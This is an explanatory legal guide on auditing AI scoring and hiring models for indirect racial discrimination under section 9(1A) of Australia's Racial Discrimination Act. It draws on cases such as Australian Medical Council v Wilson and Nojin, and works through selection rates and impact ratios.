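# Auditing AI systems for racial discrimination under Australia's Racial Discrimination Act

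## The Act's rule on neutral requirements, and what an audit of an AI system examines

The Racial Discrimination Act 1975 (Cth) ("the Act") is Australia's federal law against racial discrimination. The Whitlam government introduced it on 13 February 1975, and it came into full force on 31 October, as Attorney-General Michelle Rowland recounted in *Racial Discrimination Act 50th Anniversary* (2025). The Act brought into domestic law the obligations Australia had accepted that September by ratifying the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination, a United Nations treaty.

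The Act's drafters did not have in mind software that ranks job applicants, which employers, lenders and government agencies now use. Australia had no AI-specific legislation on racial discrimination in March 2024, when the national human rights body, the Australian Human Rights Commission ("the Commission"), made a submission to the United Nations on the subject, titled *Thematic Report on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Racial Discrimination* (2024). People who suspect that a program has disadvantaged them because of their race therefore have to rely on general discrimination law. The provision of the Act that best fits their situation is section 9(1A), which concerns requirements that look neutral, such as passing an exam, holding a licence or scoring at least 70. Such a requirement is worded the same for everybody, but some groups still meet it far less often than others.

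### Direct discrimination under section 9(1)

The Act's main prohibition is section 9(1). The current text, in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Racial Discrimination Act 1975* (1975), covers any act that distinguishes between, excludes, restricts or favours people "based on" race, colour, descent, national origin or ethnic origin. The act is unlawful if its purpose or effect is to destroy or impair people's equal enjoyment of a human right or fundamental freedom in public life. Lawyers call this direct discrimination. Below, "racial group" means people who share one of those five characteristics. The protected rights include those in article 5 of the Convention, but courts do not treat that list as complete. In a 2008 case against the airline Qantas, the Federal Court accepted that racist remarks to an employee can impair the protected right to work or to just conditions of work.

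The phrase "based on" requires a close relationship between race and the act, not strict cause and effect. *Federal Discrimination Law* (2016), the Australian Human Rights Commission's guide to the case law, traces this reading to a 1998 case brought by a Macedonian teachers' association, in which Justice Weinberg took the phrase to mean "by reference to". An appeal court later endorsed his reading.

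Race must still play some part in the decision, which makes section 9(1) hard to apply to neutral criteria. In *Trindall v NSW Commissioner of Police* (2005), a man of Aboriginal and African descent complained that the police had restricted his work because he had sickle cell trait, an inherited condition most common among people of black African descent. Federal Magistrate Driver rejected the claim of racial discrimination, finding that the police had acted on the trait and that the man's African heritage was not a conscious factor. A hiring program is usually in a similar position, because it acts on something that varies with race, such as a postcode, while race itself does not appear in the data.

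### The four elements of section 9(1A)

Section 9(1A) deals with neutral criteria directly. It applies when four things are true together:

1. A person requires someone else to comply with a "term, condition or requirement" (a "requirement", for short).
2. The requirement is not reasonable in the circumstances of the case.
3. The other person does not or cannot comply with it.
4. Having to comply has the purpose or effect of impairing the equal enjoyment of a human right or fundamental freedom by people of that person's racial group.

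If all four elements are present, the law treats requiring compliance as though it were based on race. This is indirect discrimination. The complainant must prove every element, including that the requirement is unreasonable.

So a requirement can exclude most of a racial group and still be lawful if it is reasonable. The Commission's guide describes a 1992 decision about the closure of a primary school in Alice Springs whose pupils were almost all Aboriginal. They then had to attend schools that were less well equipped for them. The commissioner who heard the complaint shared some of the families' concerns. But the families had to prove that the requirement to attend the other schools was unreasonable, and the evidence about those schools conflicted and did not persuade the commissioner.

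A claim can also fail when the judge finds the requirement unreasonable. In *AB v New South Wales* (2005), a selective high school turned away a boy of Romanian origin because he was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. Driver, who also heard this case, thought the requirement unreasonable, but the boy lost because he had no evidence that people of Australian national origin, as a class, could meet it more easily than people of Romanian national origin. Of all the parts of a case, this comparison between groups is the one an audit can best supply.

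Impairment is assessed across a whole racial group, and statistics on thousands of applicants can help show it, but a member of that group who did not meet the requirement must still come forward. That person need not show that meeting it was impossible, since "does not" comply is enough. If the person argues that they "cannot" comply, courts look at what is possible in practice. The standard illustration is a British case about a dress code that ruled out turbans. A Sikh can literally take off a turban, but the House of Lords declined to read "can" that way.

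The Act also doesn't require anyone to have intended harm, because the words "purpose or effect" make the effect sufficient. Direct discrimination doesn't require intent to harm either. In a 2008 case, a magistrate found that a community radio board had breached section 9(1) by refusing membership to two Aboriginal women, despite finding no malice. This makes the Act easier to apply to software, because a program has no motives to examine and the organisation using it may not know that one group is getting worse results.

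The nearest American equivalent to the Act's rule on neutral requirements is called disparate impact. The British rule on indirect discrimination descends from it, as Mr Justice Browne-Wilkinson explained in a passage that appears in Brightmine's employment-law guide *Race discrimination 2*. In an American employment case, once a worker proves a large enough difference in outcomes, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business, whereas under the Australian Act the complainant must prove that the requirement is unreasonable.

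### Why Parliament added the rule in 1990

Parliament added section 9(1A) to the original Act through the *Law and Justice Legislation Amendment Act 1990*, which also dealt with marriage notices, bail and the copying of circuit designs. Some lawyers had thought section 9(1) already covered indirect discrimination, and according to the Commission's guide, the amendment probably served to remove doubt about that.

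There is some doubt about how the two subsections fit together. In 1996 the Full Court of the Federal Court held that they are mutually exclusive, so that one act cannot be both direct and indirect discrimination. Twenty years later Justice Griffiths suggested, in a remark that was not needed for the decision, that the question might still be open. Complainants can plead direct and indirect discrimination as alternatives. An auditor would be wise to record enough about how a program works to support either claim, because the parties may dispute which one applies until the case ends.

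Two other changes made by the 1990 amendments matter for automated decisions. Under the new section 18, an act counts as done because of race if race was one of the reasons for it, even a minor reason. Section 18A makes an employer or principal liable for an act by an employee or agent in connection with their duties, unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent the act.

Parliament has not amended section 9 since 1990. The endnotes to the official compilation of the *Racial Discrimination Act 1975* record only that year's amendment to the section, and in early 2026 the Federal Register of Legislation still listed the compilation of 13 December 2022 as the latest version.

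### How the rule reaches jobs, housing and services

Sections 11 to 15 prohibit discrimination in particular areas of life. They cover acts done "by reason of" race, whereas section 9(1) covers acts involving a distinction "based on" race. Section 9(1A) ends with both phrases, treating an unreasonable requirement as involving a distinction "based on" race or as an act done "by reason of" it. Including both phrases connects the rule to the rest of Part II of the Act. In *Australian Medical Council v Sir Ronald Wilson*, the 1996 Federal Court of Australia case about an overseas-trained doctor, Chief Justice Black explained that requiring compliance becomes unlawful through section 9(1A) working together with section 9(1). In *Jin v University of Queensland* (2015), Judge Jarrett accepted that indirect discrimination can also lead to a breach of section 13, which covers goods and services.

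| Section | What it covers | A decision that software might make or assist |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Access to places, vehicles and facilities open to the public | Refusing entry to a venue after a face-recognition match |
| 12 | Sale and letting of land, housing and business premises | Ranking rental applicants |
| 13 | Goods and services for the public, including banking, insurance and credit | Scoring a loan application |
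| 14 | Joining a trade union | Screening membership applications |
| 15 | Hiring, conditions of work, training, promotion and dismissal | Scoring job applicants |

The court in *Jin* also decided that the rule on indirect discrimination does not protect people as immigrants, although section 5 of the Act adds immigrant status to several of the specific prohibitions. In 2007 Justice Nicholson held that indirect discrimination does not apply to section 12(1)(d), which covers refusing to let someone occupy land or accommodation. The appeal court expressed no view on the point, so anyone auditing a program that screens tenants cannot be sure whether the rule applies to such refusals.

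Section 15(1) prohibits an employer from refusing, by reason of race, to employ someone on available work for which that person "is qualified". An employer could argue that applicants with low scores are not qualified, and the dispute would then be about whether the score measures qualification at all. Section 15(2) prohibits recruiters from treating a job seeker less favourably, by reason of race, than others in the same circumstances. Section 9 does not require that the person be qualified or that the comparison be with others in the same circumstances, and section 9(4) prevents the later sections from narrowing it. An auditor of a hiring program should therefore consider both sections 9 and 15.

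### Models, scores and cut-offs

Here, a model is a program that turns facts about a case into a prediction. Its designers collect training data rather than writing the rules by hand. For a hiring model, the data might be records of past applicants that include outcomes such as whether a manager hired them or whether they stayed a year. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program until its predictions match those outcomes as closely as it can.

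The prediction is usually a score, which affects people only once someone chooses a cut-off. People who score at or above the cut-off get the favourable outcome. The choice of cut-off often depends on practical limits, such as how many interviews the staff can fit in.

Designers can leave race out of the inputs and the outcomes may still be unequal. A little notation makes the reason clear. Let $X$ stand for everything the model receives about an applicant, $f(X)$ for the score, $c$ for the cut-off and $R$ for the applicant's racial group. The share of group $r$ that gets through is

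$$P\big(f(X) \ge c \mid R = r\big).$$

The function $f$ does not use $R$, but the share of each group that reaches $c$ depends on how the inputs $X$ are distributed within that group. If members of one group more often have inputs that lead to low scores, a smaller share of them reaches $c$.

Inputs can differ in this way for several reasons, not all of which involve a mistake by the designers. The obvious one is past prejudice. If managers used to pass over good candidates from one group, the training data record those candidates as rejections, and training uses those rejections as if they reflected merit. The Commission's submission describes the same process in policing. Where police have watched a group more closely for years, its members have more convictions, and a tool trained on those convictions will tend to rate them as more dangerous.

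Deleting race from the data doesn't fix this, because other inputs can carry the same information. In the submission's example, people of similar ethnic background often live in the same areas, so a tool that uses postcodes may indirectly take account of race. Such an input is called a proxy variable.

An AI system can produce racially biased results because of what its designers chose to predict. A 2019 study found this bias in an algorithm that many hospitals used to pick out patients who needed extra medical care. The algorithm was trained on past health care spending and treated low spending as a sign of good health. Black patients had less money to spend than white patients, so the algorithm rated white patients as needing more care.

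Training data may also contain too few members of a group for the predictions about them to be reliable. Outcomes can be just as unequal when the model is accurate but the groups differ on something that matters for the job, perhaps because one of them had worse schooling. Whether those outcomes are unlawful depends on whether the requirement is reasonable, which cannot be determined by a formula applied to the outcomes.

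### What an audit looks at

An audit of a deployed model systematically examines decisions that the model has already made, or helped to make, about real people. The auditor may work for the deployer (the organisation that uses the model) or come from outside. Either way, the auditor uses each person's inputs, score and outcome, the cut-off in force at the time, and whatever the deployer's staff did after seeing the score. The auditor compares outcomes between racial groups, then looks for features of the model or the procedure that explain any difference.

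In a test before release, by contrast, the vendor (the company that builds or sells the model) runs the model on stored or made-up records to see how it is likely to behave. This is well worth doing because faults are cheaper to fix at that stage, but the records may look nothing like those of the people who later apply to a particular employer. The deployer may also choose a different cut-off, and its recruiters may overrule low scores for some candidates and not for others. An update can change the model after the test, so an audit should state the version and dates it covers.

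Section 9(1A) applies only if one person imposed a requirement and another did not comply with it, and reasonableness depends on "the circumstances of the case". Nobody has applied for anything when a model is tested before release, so a bad result is a warning and not yet a breach. A good result is only weak evidence of what will happen once the model is in use. An audit of real decisions comes much closer to showing what the Act requires, but it is still evidence rather than a ruling. A complaint must go to the Commission before a court can grant a remedy.

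### A hiring example

Suppose an employer uses a model to score 10,000 job applicants. The model does not receive the applicants' race. The employer advances everyone who scores 70 or above to the next round, including 240 of the 1,000 applicants in one racial group and 3,600 of the 9,000 others.

This invented example has the ingredients of a claim under section 9(1A). The minimum score of 70 looks like a requirement, and some applicants did not meet it. Members of one group met it less often than everyone else, and those who fell short missed a chance at a job. The figures don't show whether it was reasonable to demand that score from that model for that work, so they can't establish on their own that the employer broke the law. Calculating them also requires knowing which 1,000 applicants belong to the group, and an employer whose application form never asked about race would not have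 that information.

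## How the leading case judged a ranked examination

The leading case on section 9(1A) is *Australian Medical Council v Wilson*, which three judges of the Federal Court of Australia decided on 17 July 1996. It concerned a written examination for doctors. Only the highest scorers went on to the next stage, and the rule for choosing them did not mention race. The Court overturned a finding of racial discrimination by three human rights commissioners, one of whom was the Wilson of the title. A hiring model with a cut-off works in much the same way as the examination, so the judges' reasoning is a good guide to how an Australian court might treat such a model.

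### The examination and the quota

Burney Siddiqui, who made the complaint, graduated in medicine from Osmania University in India in 1982. He moved to Australia in 1987, after answering a health department's advertisement for doctors, and worked in public hospitals under temporary registration. To register fully, he had to pass two examinations run by the Australian Medical Council ("the Council"), first a multiple-choice paper and then a clinical examination. Graduates of medical schools accredited by the Council, all of which were at Australian and New Zealand universities, were exempt from both.

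Until 1992, candidates who scored at least 50% overall and 40% in each subject could go on to the clinical examination. That July, Australia's health ministers asked the Council to let through only the top 200 each year, and the Council agreed eight days later. The ministers thought the country had too many doctors, and officials blamed the growing number for the rising cost of Medicare, the public insurance scheme.

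Siddiqui had failed the multiple-choice paper three times before the quota applied. He then reached the minimum standard at three sittings under the quota but never got a place.

| Sitting | Siddiqui's score | Siddiqui's rank |
|---|---|---|
| October 1992 | 54% | 221st of 467 |
| April 1993 | 54% | 148th of 345 |
| April 1994 | 56% | 234th of 619 |

Siddiqui's rank of 148th in April 1993 was not enough, because the 200 places were for the whole year, not for each sitting. The table also shows how a quota differs from a fixed pass mark. Siddiqui scored 54% at two sittings but got quite different ranks, depending on who else sat the paper. An employer that interviews the 200 applicants with the highest model scores is also using a quota. Its cut-off is the 200th applicant's score, which changes with every intake.

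In August 1995 the Commission, then called the Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission, upheld Siddiqui's complaint of indirect discrimination. The commissioners accepted that overseas-trained doctors should sit an examination and that a quota of 200 was reasonable, but they objected to the stage at which the Council applied the quota. They did not think a doctor who had shown enough medical knowledge should have to sit the same paper again within a year or so because other people had done better. The Council could have limited the number of people who sat the paper, or let those who passed wait their turn for a place. The commissioners awarded Siddiqui $50,000: $10,000 for hurt feelings and humiliation, $15,000 for lost economic opportunities and $25,000 for legal expenses.

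The Council and the Commonwealth health minister asked the Federal Court to review the ruling. Siddiqui, who thought the award was too small, also asked for a review. The Court set aside the ruling and the award and dismissed the complaint.

### Why this was not direct discrimination

Siddiqui argued that the examination and the quota were direct discrimination, because the Council imposed them on doctors from overseas. The judges disagreed because the Council's rule depended on which medical school a doctor had attended, so it exempted an Indian who had studied in Melbourne but not an Australian who had studied abroad. Justice Sackville considered whether the Council used medical school as a cover for national origin and found nothing to suggest that it did. Of the 883 first-year medical students in Australia whose birthplace was on record in 1994, 308 were born outside Australia and New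 Zealand, including 210 in Asia.

Justice Heerey gave the dictation test in the *Immigration Restriction Act 1901* as an example of a neutral-looking test that would have been direct discrimination. Officers could exclude anyone who failed to write out fifty words dictated in a European language, and they chose the language. The provision did not mention race, but the government's lawyer told the High Court in 1934 that it was designed mainly to keep out Asian migrants. A deployer could likewise discriminate directly if it chose a model's inputs in order to exclude a racial group, even if the inputs looked neutral.

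### What the requirement was, and who failed it

Siddiqui described the requirement both as having to sit any examination at all and as having to sit the multiple-choice paper and finish in the top 200. Heerey held that the Commission was entitled to accept either version. This helps complainants, because an examination can be reasonable even if a particular use of its results is not. Someone complaining about a hiring model could similarly object to automated scoring as a whole or only to the cut-off.

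Heerey also treated the Council as the body that imposed the requirement, although the idea came from ministers it could not easily refuse. He thought the Commission could properly have found that the Commonwealth minister was a party to inciting the Council. Section 17 of the Act prohibits inciting an unlawful act.

The Council argued that Siddiqui's failures did not count as failing to comply, because "does not comply" referred to a fixed characteristic that would always prevent someone from meeting the requirement, and Siddiqui might have done better at another sitting. Heerey answered that nobody can fail an examination without attempting it, so the Commission was right to look back at the results. The Council's reading would also have excluded physical and intellectual tests from section 9(1A) whenever a few members of the complainant's group could pass them.

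Sackville agreed. He thought this element was mainly meant to ensure that the requirement had disadvantaged the complainant in some way. By that reasoning, a job applicant who scores 68 when the cut-off is 70 does not comply, even if the next version of the model would have given the same application 72.

### Why ranking by merit was reasonable

All three judges ruled against Siddiqui on reasonableness. The commissioners had identified other ways of running the quota, said they had heard "no convincing explanation" for not using them, and concluded that the Council had acted unreasonably. Heerey held that this reasoning reversed the burden of proof, because Siddiqui had to show that the Council's method was not rational, logical and understandable.

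This is a difficulty for anyone complaining about a model. An auditor may find a less discriminatory alternative, which is useful evidence, but the deployer does not have to explain why it chose something else. Other federal laws are more favourable to complainants. Sackville pointed out that Parliament had changed the Sex Discrimination Act in 1995 so that whoever imposes a requirement has to prove that it is reasonable. The Age Discrimination Act 2004 does the same, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's guide.

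The commissioners had accepted a quota of 200, and Heerey thought it could not be called irrational to fill those places with the 200 highest scorers. Doctors need a large body of complex knowledge, and the examination tested it. He conceded that this was not necessarily the perfect or only way to choose the best doctors. He also declined to decide whether the quota was good policy, because the supply of doctors involves economic and political questions that he did not think a court should settle.

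A deployer could partly rely on this reasoning to defend a model that ranks people. Heerey could assume that a doctor needs medical knowledge, but a hiring model trained on managers' past choices does not necessarily rank by merit, so the connection between its score and the job may be disputed. A complainant who could prove that the scores had little to do with job performance would have an argument that Siddiqui did not have.

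The case also gives little guidance on how much inequality a merit ranking can justify. Heerey quoted an established test under which a court weighs a requirement's discriminatory effect against the reasons for it. The court had very little discriminatory effect to weigh here, because the quota had not reduced the share of Indian-born doctors who went forward.

### The disagreement over the comparison group

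The fourth element of section 9(1A) concerns enjoying a right "on an equal footing", but the section does not specify the comparison group. The Commission had compared overseas-trained doctors with graduates of accredited medical schools, who did not face the examination or the quota.

Heerey thought the Commission should have compared Indian doctors with other overseas-trained doctors, because everyone in the comparison had to face the same requirement. A neutral requirement has no obvious connection with race, and he thought the only way to find one was to see how different groups fared under it. He relied on *Australian Iron and Steel v Banovic*, a 1989 High Court sex discrimination case in which Justice Dawson discussed how to choose the pool of people within which a court compares proportions.

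Sackville read the section more broadly. Unlike section 9(1A), the law in *Banovic* expressly required courts to compare the proportions of men and women who could comply. He also pointed out that members of a racial group may be worse off because they must meet a condition that others do not. If section 9(1) covers only direct discrimination, section 9(1A) must cover all indirect discrimination, and Sackville was reluctant to narrow it without clear words from Parliament.

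Chief Justice Black agreed with Sackville. He reasoned that "equal footing" must mean the same in section 9(1A) as in section 9(1), where it is a broad idea that involves looking at how the rest of the community enjoys the right.

Two of the three judges preferred the wider comparison, but neither had to decide the point because the complaint had already failed on reasonableness. A judge in a new case would therefore be freer to depart from their view on comparison than from the ruling on the burden of proof.

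If an employer used a model to score applicants, Heerey's comparison would include only the people it scored. Black and Sackville's could also include people who got jobs without being scored, perhaps because a current employee referred them. If a deployer lets some applicants skip the model, an auditor should record who they were, because a court might consider them relevant.

### What the figures showed

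Heerey explained exactly what Siddiqui would have had to prove. Suppose that $N$ people face a requirement and $A$ of them meet it, and that $n$ of the $N$ belong to the complainant's group and $a$ of those $n$ meet it. Heerey's condition was that the group's share of the successful candidates is smaller than its share of all candidates:

$$\frac{a}{A} < \frac{n}{N}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $A/n$ gives

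$$\frac{a}{n} < \frac{A}{N},$$

which means that the group's selection rate is lower than the overall selection rate. Heerey was therefore describing a comparison of selection rates, although he put it in terms of shares.

Siddiqui's lawyers did not try to prove this, and the figures would not have helped them. Sackville's reasons include totals for the three examinations held between October 1992 and April 1994. The selection rates in this table are calculated from those totals.

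| Place of birth | Sat the examination | Got a place in the quota | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 182 | 53 | 29.1% |
| Elsewhere | 1,249 | 351 | 28.1% |
| All candidates | 1,431 | 404 | 28.2% |

Indian-born doctors made up 12.7% of the candidates and 13.1% of those who got a place. Dividing their selection rate by everyone else's gives the impact ratio:

$$\frac{53/182}{351/1249} \approx 1.04.$$

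A ratio above 1 means the group did better than the comparison group. The difference here is tiny, and if two of the 53 places had gone to doctors born elsewhere, the ratio would have been just below 1. Still, there is no sign that the quota put Indian-born doctors at a disadvantage compared with others who sat the paper.

These figures have limits that also matter in an audit. The total of 1,431 is the sum of the three sittings, so it counts repeat candidates more than once, including Siddiqui, who is counted three times. The figures also record place of birth, which can differ from national origin.

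The result changes if the comparison group is graduates of accredited schools. None of them needed a place in the quota, so in effect they all got past this stage, while fewer than a third of the overseas-trained candidates did. Almost everyone who faced the quota was born abroad, and the records listed only 15 of the 1,431 candidates as born in Australia. The commissioners relied on this kind of comparison when they found that the quota had impaired the right to work of people who were not of Australian or New Zealand origin.

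Sackville allowed the comparison but doubted that this was enough. Section 9(1A) concerns people of the complainant's own national origin, which was Indian. People of Indian origin living in Australia could apply to an Australian medical school like anyone else. There was no evidence that those schools had too few of them, or of how many they had. The figures did not separate Indian students from others born in Asia. Sackville said only that he was "inclined" to think the required effect was missing, and Black agreed. An obvious reply is that equal access to Australian medical schools is little help to someone who qualified in Hyderabad before emigrating.

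### The end of the quota and the complaint to the United Nations

The Council dropped the quota in October 1995, two months after the Commission's decision and before the Court ruled. It told the 281 candidates who had missed out that they could now take the clinical examination. The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, the United Nations body that monitors the racial discrimination convention, recounts these events in *B. M. S. v. Australia* (1997). B. M. S. was Siddiqui, who had complained to the Committee two days after losing in the Federal Court.

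The Australian government argued that the end of the quota had made the complaint pointless. The Committee disagreed, noting that the Court's decision would allow the quota to return at any time. It also did not accept that abolishing the quota resolved a complaint about the years when it had applied. In August 1997 it ruled the complaint about the examination and the quota admissible.

On 12 March 1999 the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination found that Australia had not violated the convention. Every overseas-trained doctor had faced the same examinations and quota, and Siddiqui's evidence did not show that the system worked against people of a particular race or national origin. The Committee added that even if the system favoured graduates of Australian and New Zealand schools, that would not necessarily be racial discrimination, because medical students in Australia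 did not share a single national origin. This reasoning is close to Sackville's on the wider comparison.

Siddiqui's lawyers had argued that a rule about where doctors trained was in effect a rule about national origin, because most people train in the country where they were born. This argument treats the medical school as a proxy variable. In the government's figures for 1994, Indian doctors were 16.48% of those who sat the multiple-choice paper and 16.83% of those who passed, so there was no sign that the paper itself favoured other nationalities over them.

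The clinical examination was different. Siddiqui's lawyers gave the Committee these pass rates for 1995 to 1997:

| Place of birth | Pass rate in the clinical examination |
|---|---|
| South Africa | 81.1% |
| United Kingdom and Ireland | 77.1% |
| Western Europe | 62.5% |
| United States or Canada | 55.6% |
| India | 45.9% |
| Middle East | 43.6% |
| Asia | 43.5% |

The impact ratio for Indian-born candidates, compared with those from the United Kingdom and Ireland, is about 0.60. The lawyers asked whether the gap came from differences in medical education or from the examiners' conscious or unconscious prejudice. The Committee did not discuss these figures in its reasons, and its opinion does not give the number of candidates behind each percentage. Even so, the figures are a good reason to audit every stage of a selection process, because an auditor who looked only at the multiple-choice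 paper would have missed the larger difference.

Siddiqui failed the clinical examination four times in 1996 and 1997. His lawyers said he had passed each of its three parts at least once, but never all three in one sitting. The Committee recommended that Australia make the Council's procedures and curriculum more transparent.

### Later rulings on section 9(1A)

Later claims have mostly depended on issues other than the comparison group. In *Kienle v Commonwealth* (2011), German workers on temporary business visas challenged a government scheme that paid employees of failed companies only if they were citizens or permanent residents. According to the Australian Human Rights Commission's guide, Federal Magistrate Lloyd-Jones held that this condition was reasonable and concerned nationality, not national origin. Sackville had drawn the same distinction in 1996, when he treated Siddiqui's national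 origin as Indian despite his Australian citizenship.

*Jin v University of Queensland* had facts more like Siddiqui's. Jin, an American, said that the entry rules for a veterinary course disadvantaged people whose first degree came from a foreign university. But she based her complaint on being an immigrant, a status that section 9(1A) does not cover.

One of two more recent disputes about language skills involved a doctor's training in psychiatry. Justice Griffiths dismissed her race discrimination claim in 2016. It was unclear whether she was also alleging indirect discrimination, but he would have rejected that claim too, according to *Maiocchi v Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Psychiatrists (No.4)*, a case summary by the law firm Holman Webb. The court had accepted evidence that psychiatrists need a high level of communication and language skills.

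The other dispute concerned an English test for paramedics. The complainant, Mr Balinda, had completed all his education in English, but not in a country that the regulator recognised (Australian Emergency Law, 2025). He lost in a lower court and tried to appeal. In *Balinda v Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency* (2025), Justice Bennett of the Federal Court dismissed the attempt because the law did not allow an appeal from that kind of decision. The court therefore did not rule on whether the test was discriminatory.

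A class action against New South Wales is much closer to a dispute about a scoring model. First Nations families are suing over the tools that child protection staff used between 1992 and 2024 to decide when to report, investigate or remove children. The families say the tools gave weight to factors such as homelessness, domestic violence and low birth weight, which are more common among First Nations people. They allege both direct and indirect discrimination.

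In *Hassen v State of New South Wales* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether the families could file their latest statement of claim. The state argued that using neutral factors with an unequal effect could only be indirect discrimination. Justice Owens accepted, for the purposes of his decision, that section 9(1A) covers all indirect discrimination, and he cited Heerey's reasons from 1996. He still thought the families had an arguable case of direct discrimination, because the chosen factors might together describe First Nations people without naming them. He did not decide whether the claim would succeed.

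Owens rejected a claim, as it was then written, that staff had applied the tools in a racially biased way. The families had inferred this from the high proportion of First Nations children in care. He accepted that such figures might help show that a particular act was based on race, but they could not show what the act was, and the families had not identified one. He let them rewrite that part of the claim.

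## Stating what the model requires, and who imposes it

An auditor applying section 9(1A) must first write down the requirement. For an examination with a pass mark, this takes one sentence. A model rarely comes with a published rule, so the auditor has to infer the requirement from the scores, the cut-off and how the deployer's staff used them.

The Australian Human Rights Commission's guide draws on two High Court cases under other discrimination laws to explain what counts as a requirement. In *Australian Iron and Steel v Banovic* (1989), a steelworks had laid off its most recent recruits first. Many women had joined late because the company had earlier been reluctant to hire them. Courts cite the case for the rule that a complainant must identify the requirement with some precision.

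*Waters v Public Transport Corporation* (1991) is more favourable to complainants. Victoria's transport authority decided to remove conductors from some trams, and people with disabilities complained. A requirement can be implicit in what an organisation does, so removing conductors could amount to requiring passengers to manage without one, even if nobody announced such a rule. Justice McHugh thought a requirement could include circumstances that people must have "obeyed or endured" to use a service.

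The employer need not have told anyone about a cut-off, but the auditor can't just write that applicants had to satisfy the AI, because nobody could tell from that which applicants did. In the hiring example, the auditor could write, "To reach the next round, applicants for this job in March had to score at least 70 on version 4 of the model."

### Three ways to state the requirement

What a model requires can be stated in more than one way. In *Employment Discrimination by Algorithm* (2022), the Australian lawyer Natalie Sheard considered two hiring systems, one that marks down CVs with gaps in the work history and one that fails to recognise enthusiasm on the faces of people of colour. She described the requirement in three ways: applicants had to submit to the system, reach a certain score, or show the feature that the system rewards.

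Sheard tested these statements against newer laws, such as Victoria's, under which a requirement need only disadvantage a group. Under the Racial Discrimination Act, there must also be a person who "does not or cannot comply" with the requirement, so the choice of statement matters more. It determines who can complain, which records the auditor needs and what has to be unreasonable.

| Requirement | Who does not comply | Figures the auditor needs | What must be unreasonable |
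|---|---|---|---|
| Submit to automated scoring | People who refuse or drop out | Completion rates by racial group | Using such a system at all |
| Score at least 70 | People who score below 70 | Selection rates by racial group | This cut-off on this model |
| Have an unbroken work history | People with gaps | Rates of gaps by racial group, and their effect on scores | Rewarding this feature |

If the requirement is to submit to scoring, all 10,000 applicants complied with it. The people who might complain are missing from the data because they never finished. Suppose that 12,000 people started an application, including 1,600 from the racial group, of whom 1,000 finished. Of the 10,400 others, 9,000 finished. The completion rates are 62.5% and 86.5%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.72. Among those who finished, the selection rates are 24% and 40%, a ratio of 0.60. From the start of the application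 to the next round, the ratio is

$$\frac{240/1600}{3600/10400} \approx 0.43,$$

which is the product of the other two. An auditor who receives only the scored applications will miss the part of the difference that arose before scoring.

In Sheard's *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination* (2025), two recruiters reported drop-out rates of 50% for an automated assessment and 90% for video interviews among candidates from non-English-speaking backgrounds. Both recruited health workers, mainly from south-east Asia and India. Neither said that other candidates dropped out less often, so the figures don't establish an unequal effect. One recruiter stopped using the video system. The other attributed the drop-outs to poor motivation, and a deployer could similarly argue that people who gave up had chosen not to comply.

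Stating the requirement as a feature makes the complaint more specific, but it raises a problem about how scores work. Suppose that the model deducts 6 points for a gap in someone's work history. Let $s$ be the score that an applicant would get without the gap. The gap costs the applicant a place only if

$$70 \le s < 76.$$

An applicant whose score drops from 90 to 84 because of a gap in their work history still passes, and one who would have scored 60 without the gap fails either way. Is an unbroken work history a requirement, or only an advantage?

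The English Court of Appeal took the strict view in *Perera v Civil Service Commission* (1983). Interviewers for a government legal job weighed factors such as experience in Britain and command of English, and a candidate who was weak on one could make up for it on another. The court held that no single factor was a requirement. Australian courts do not have to follow that decision, and *Waters* points towards a more practical approach, but a deployer could use *Perera* against a claim about one input among hundreds. A claim about the cut-off avoids this problem, because a person whose final score is 68 falls below it and cannot make up the difference elsewhere.

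Whether the requirement is reasonable also depends on how the complainant describes it. Sheard thought that an employer swamped with CVs could arguably defend automated screening in general. A cut-off score on a particular model is harder to defend, because the employer would have to justify everything that determines the score, including the inputs and the outcome the designers chose to predict. If the complaint is about facial expression, the employer needs a reason to think facial expression is relevant to the job.

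The main requirement is usually best stated as reaching the cut-off. This is precise, it covers the combined effect of all the inputs, and an auditor can identify from the records who failed to meet it. The auditor can add a requirement about a particular feature if there is good evidence of its effect, and a requirement to submit to the system if many people dropped out. A complainant can then argue these requirements as alternatives.

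### Being assessed and scoring higher

The best Australian support for choosing the cut-off comes from *Nojin v Commonwealth of Australia* (2012), a case about disabled workers' wages. The Full Court of the Federal Court considered the Business Services Wage Assessment Tool, which workplaces for disabled people used to set pay. The tool involved no computer model; an assessor measured how much work a person did and tested "competencies", partly by asking questions. The results determined what percentage of the lowest award wage the person received.

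Michael Nojin, who had worked at one of these workplaces for almost 25 years, and Gordon Prior, who worked at another, both had intellectual disabilities. They argued that the competency questions relied on abstract ideas, which disadvantaged them compared with workers with other kinds of disability. Justice Buchanan considered the competencies more theoretical than practical, and noted that assessing them often had little to do with the work people did.

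The employers described the requirement as undergoing the assessment, which everyone at the two workplaces had done. If so, Nojin and Prior had complied. Justice Gray dismissed their claims in *Nojin v Commonwealth of Australia* (2011), finding that they were no less able to comply than other disabled workers and that using the tool was reasonable. The three appeal judges overturned that decision. According to Sheard's summary, they rejected the employers' description and accepted that the requirement was to obtain a higher score to earn a higher wage.

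Buchanan acknowledged that this way of putting the case "faced some conceptual difficulties". One is that "higher" has no fixed point. A worker on 40% of the award wage has complied with what was necessary to earn 40% but not with what was necessary to earn 50%. The Court's formal declaration doesn't fully resolve this, because it describes the requirement as undergoing an assessment "in order to secure a higher wage". The men could have won only if the requirement included the assessment's result, though a deployer might cite the word "undergo" to argue otherwise. The men had undergone the assessment, and the disability law at the time also protected only people who did not or could not comply.

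*Nojin* is a good guide to section 9(1A) on this point. The complainants had the same burden of proof as under the Act, although the disability law expressly required a comparison of proportions. An employer that says every applicant was free to take its automated test is making much the same argument that failed in *Nojin*. The employer's test also has a fixed cut-off of 70, while the wage tool had no fixed point.

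### Rankings, recommendations and chatbots

Many systems have no set cut-off. If a model ranks 80 applicants and a recruiter reads down the list until twelve interview slots are full, stopping at the 19th name, applicants had to be in the top 19 to be considered. Nobody knew that number in advance, but that need not matter, because the judges in *Australian Medical Council v Wilson* looked back at who had missed a place. The number can change with every vacancy, so the deployer has to log how far down each list its staff read. A cut-off can also exist without anyone giving it a number. Sheard quotes advice from the job site Seek that résumés the software doesn't match go into "an electronic black hole".

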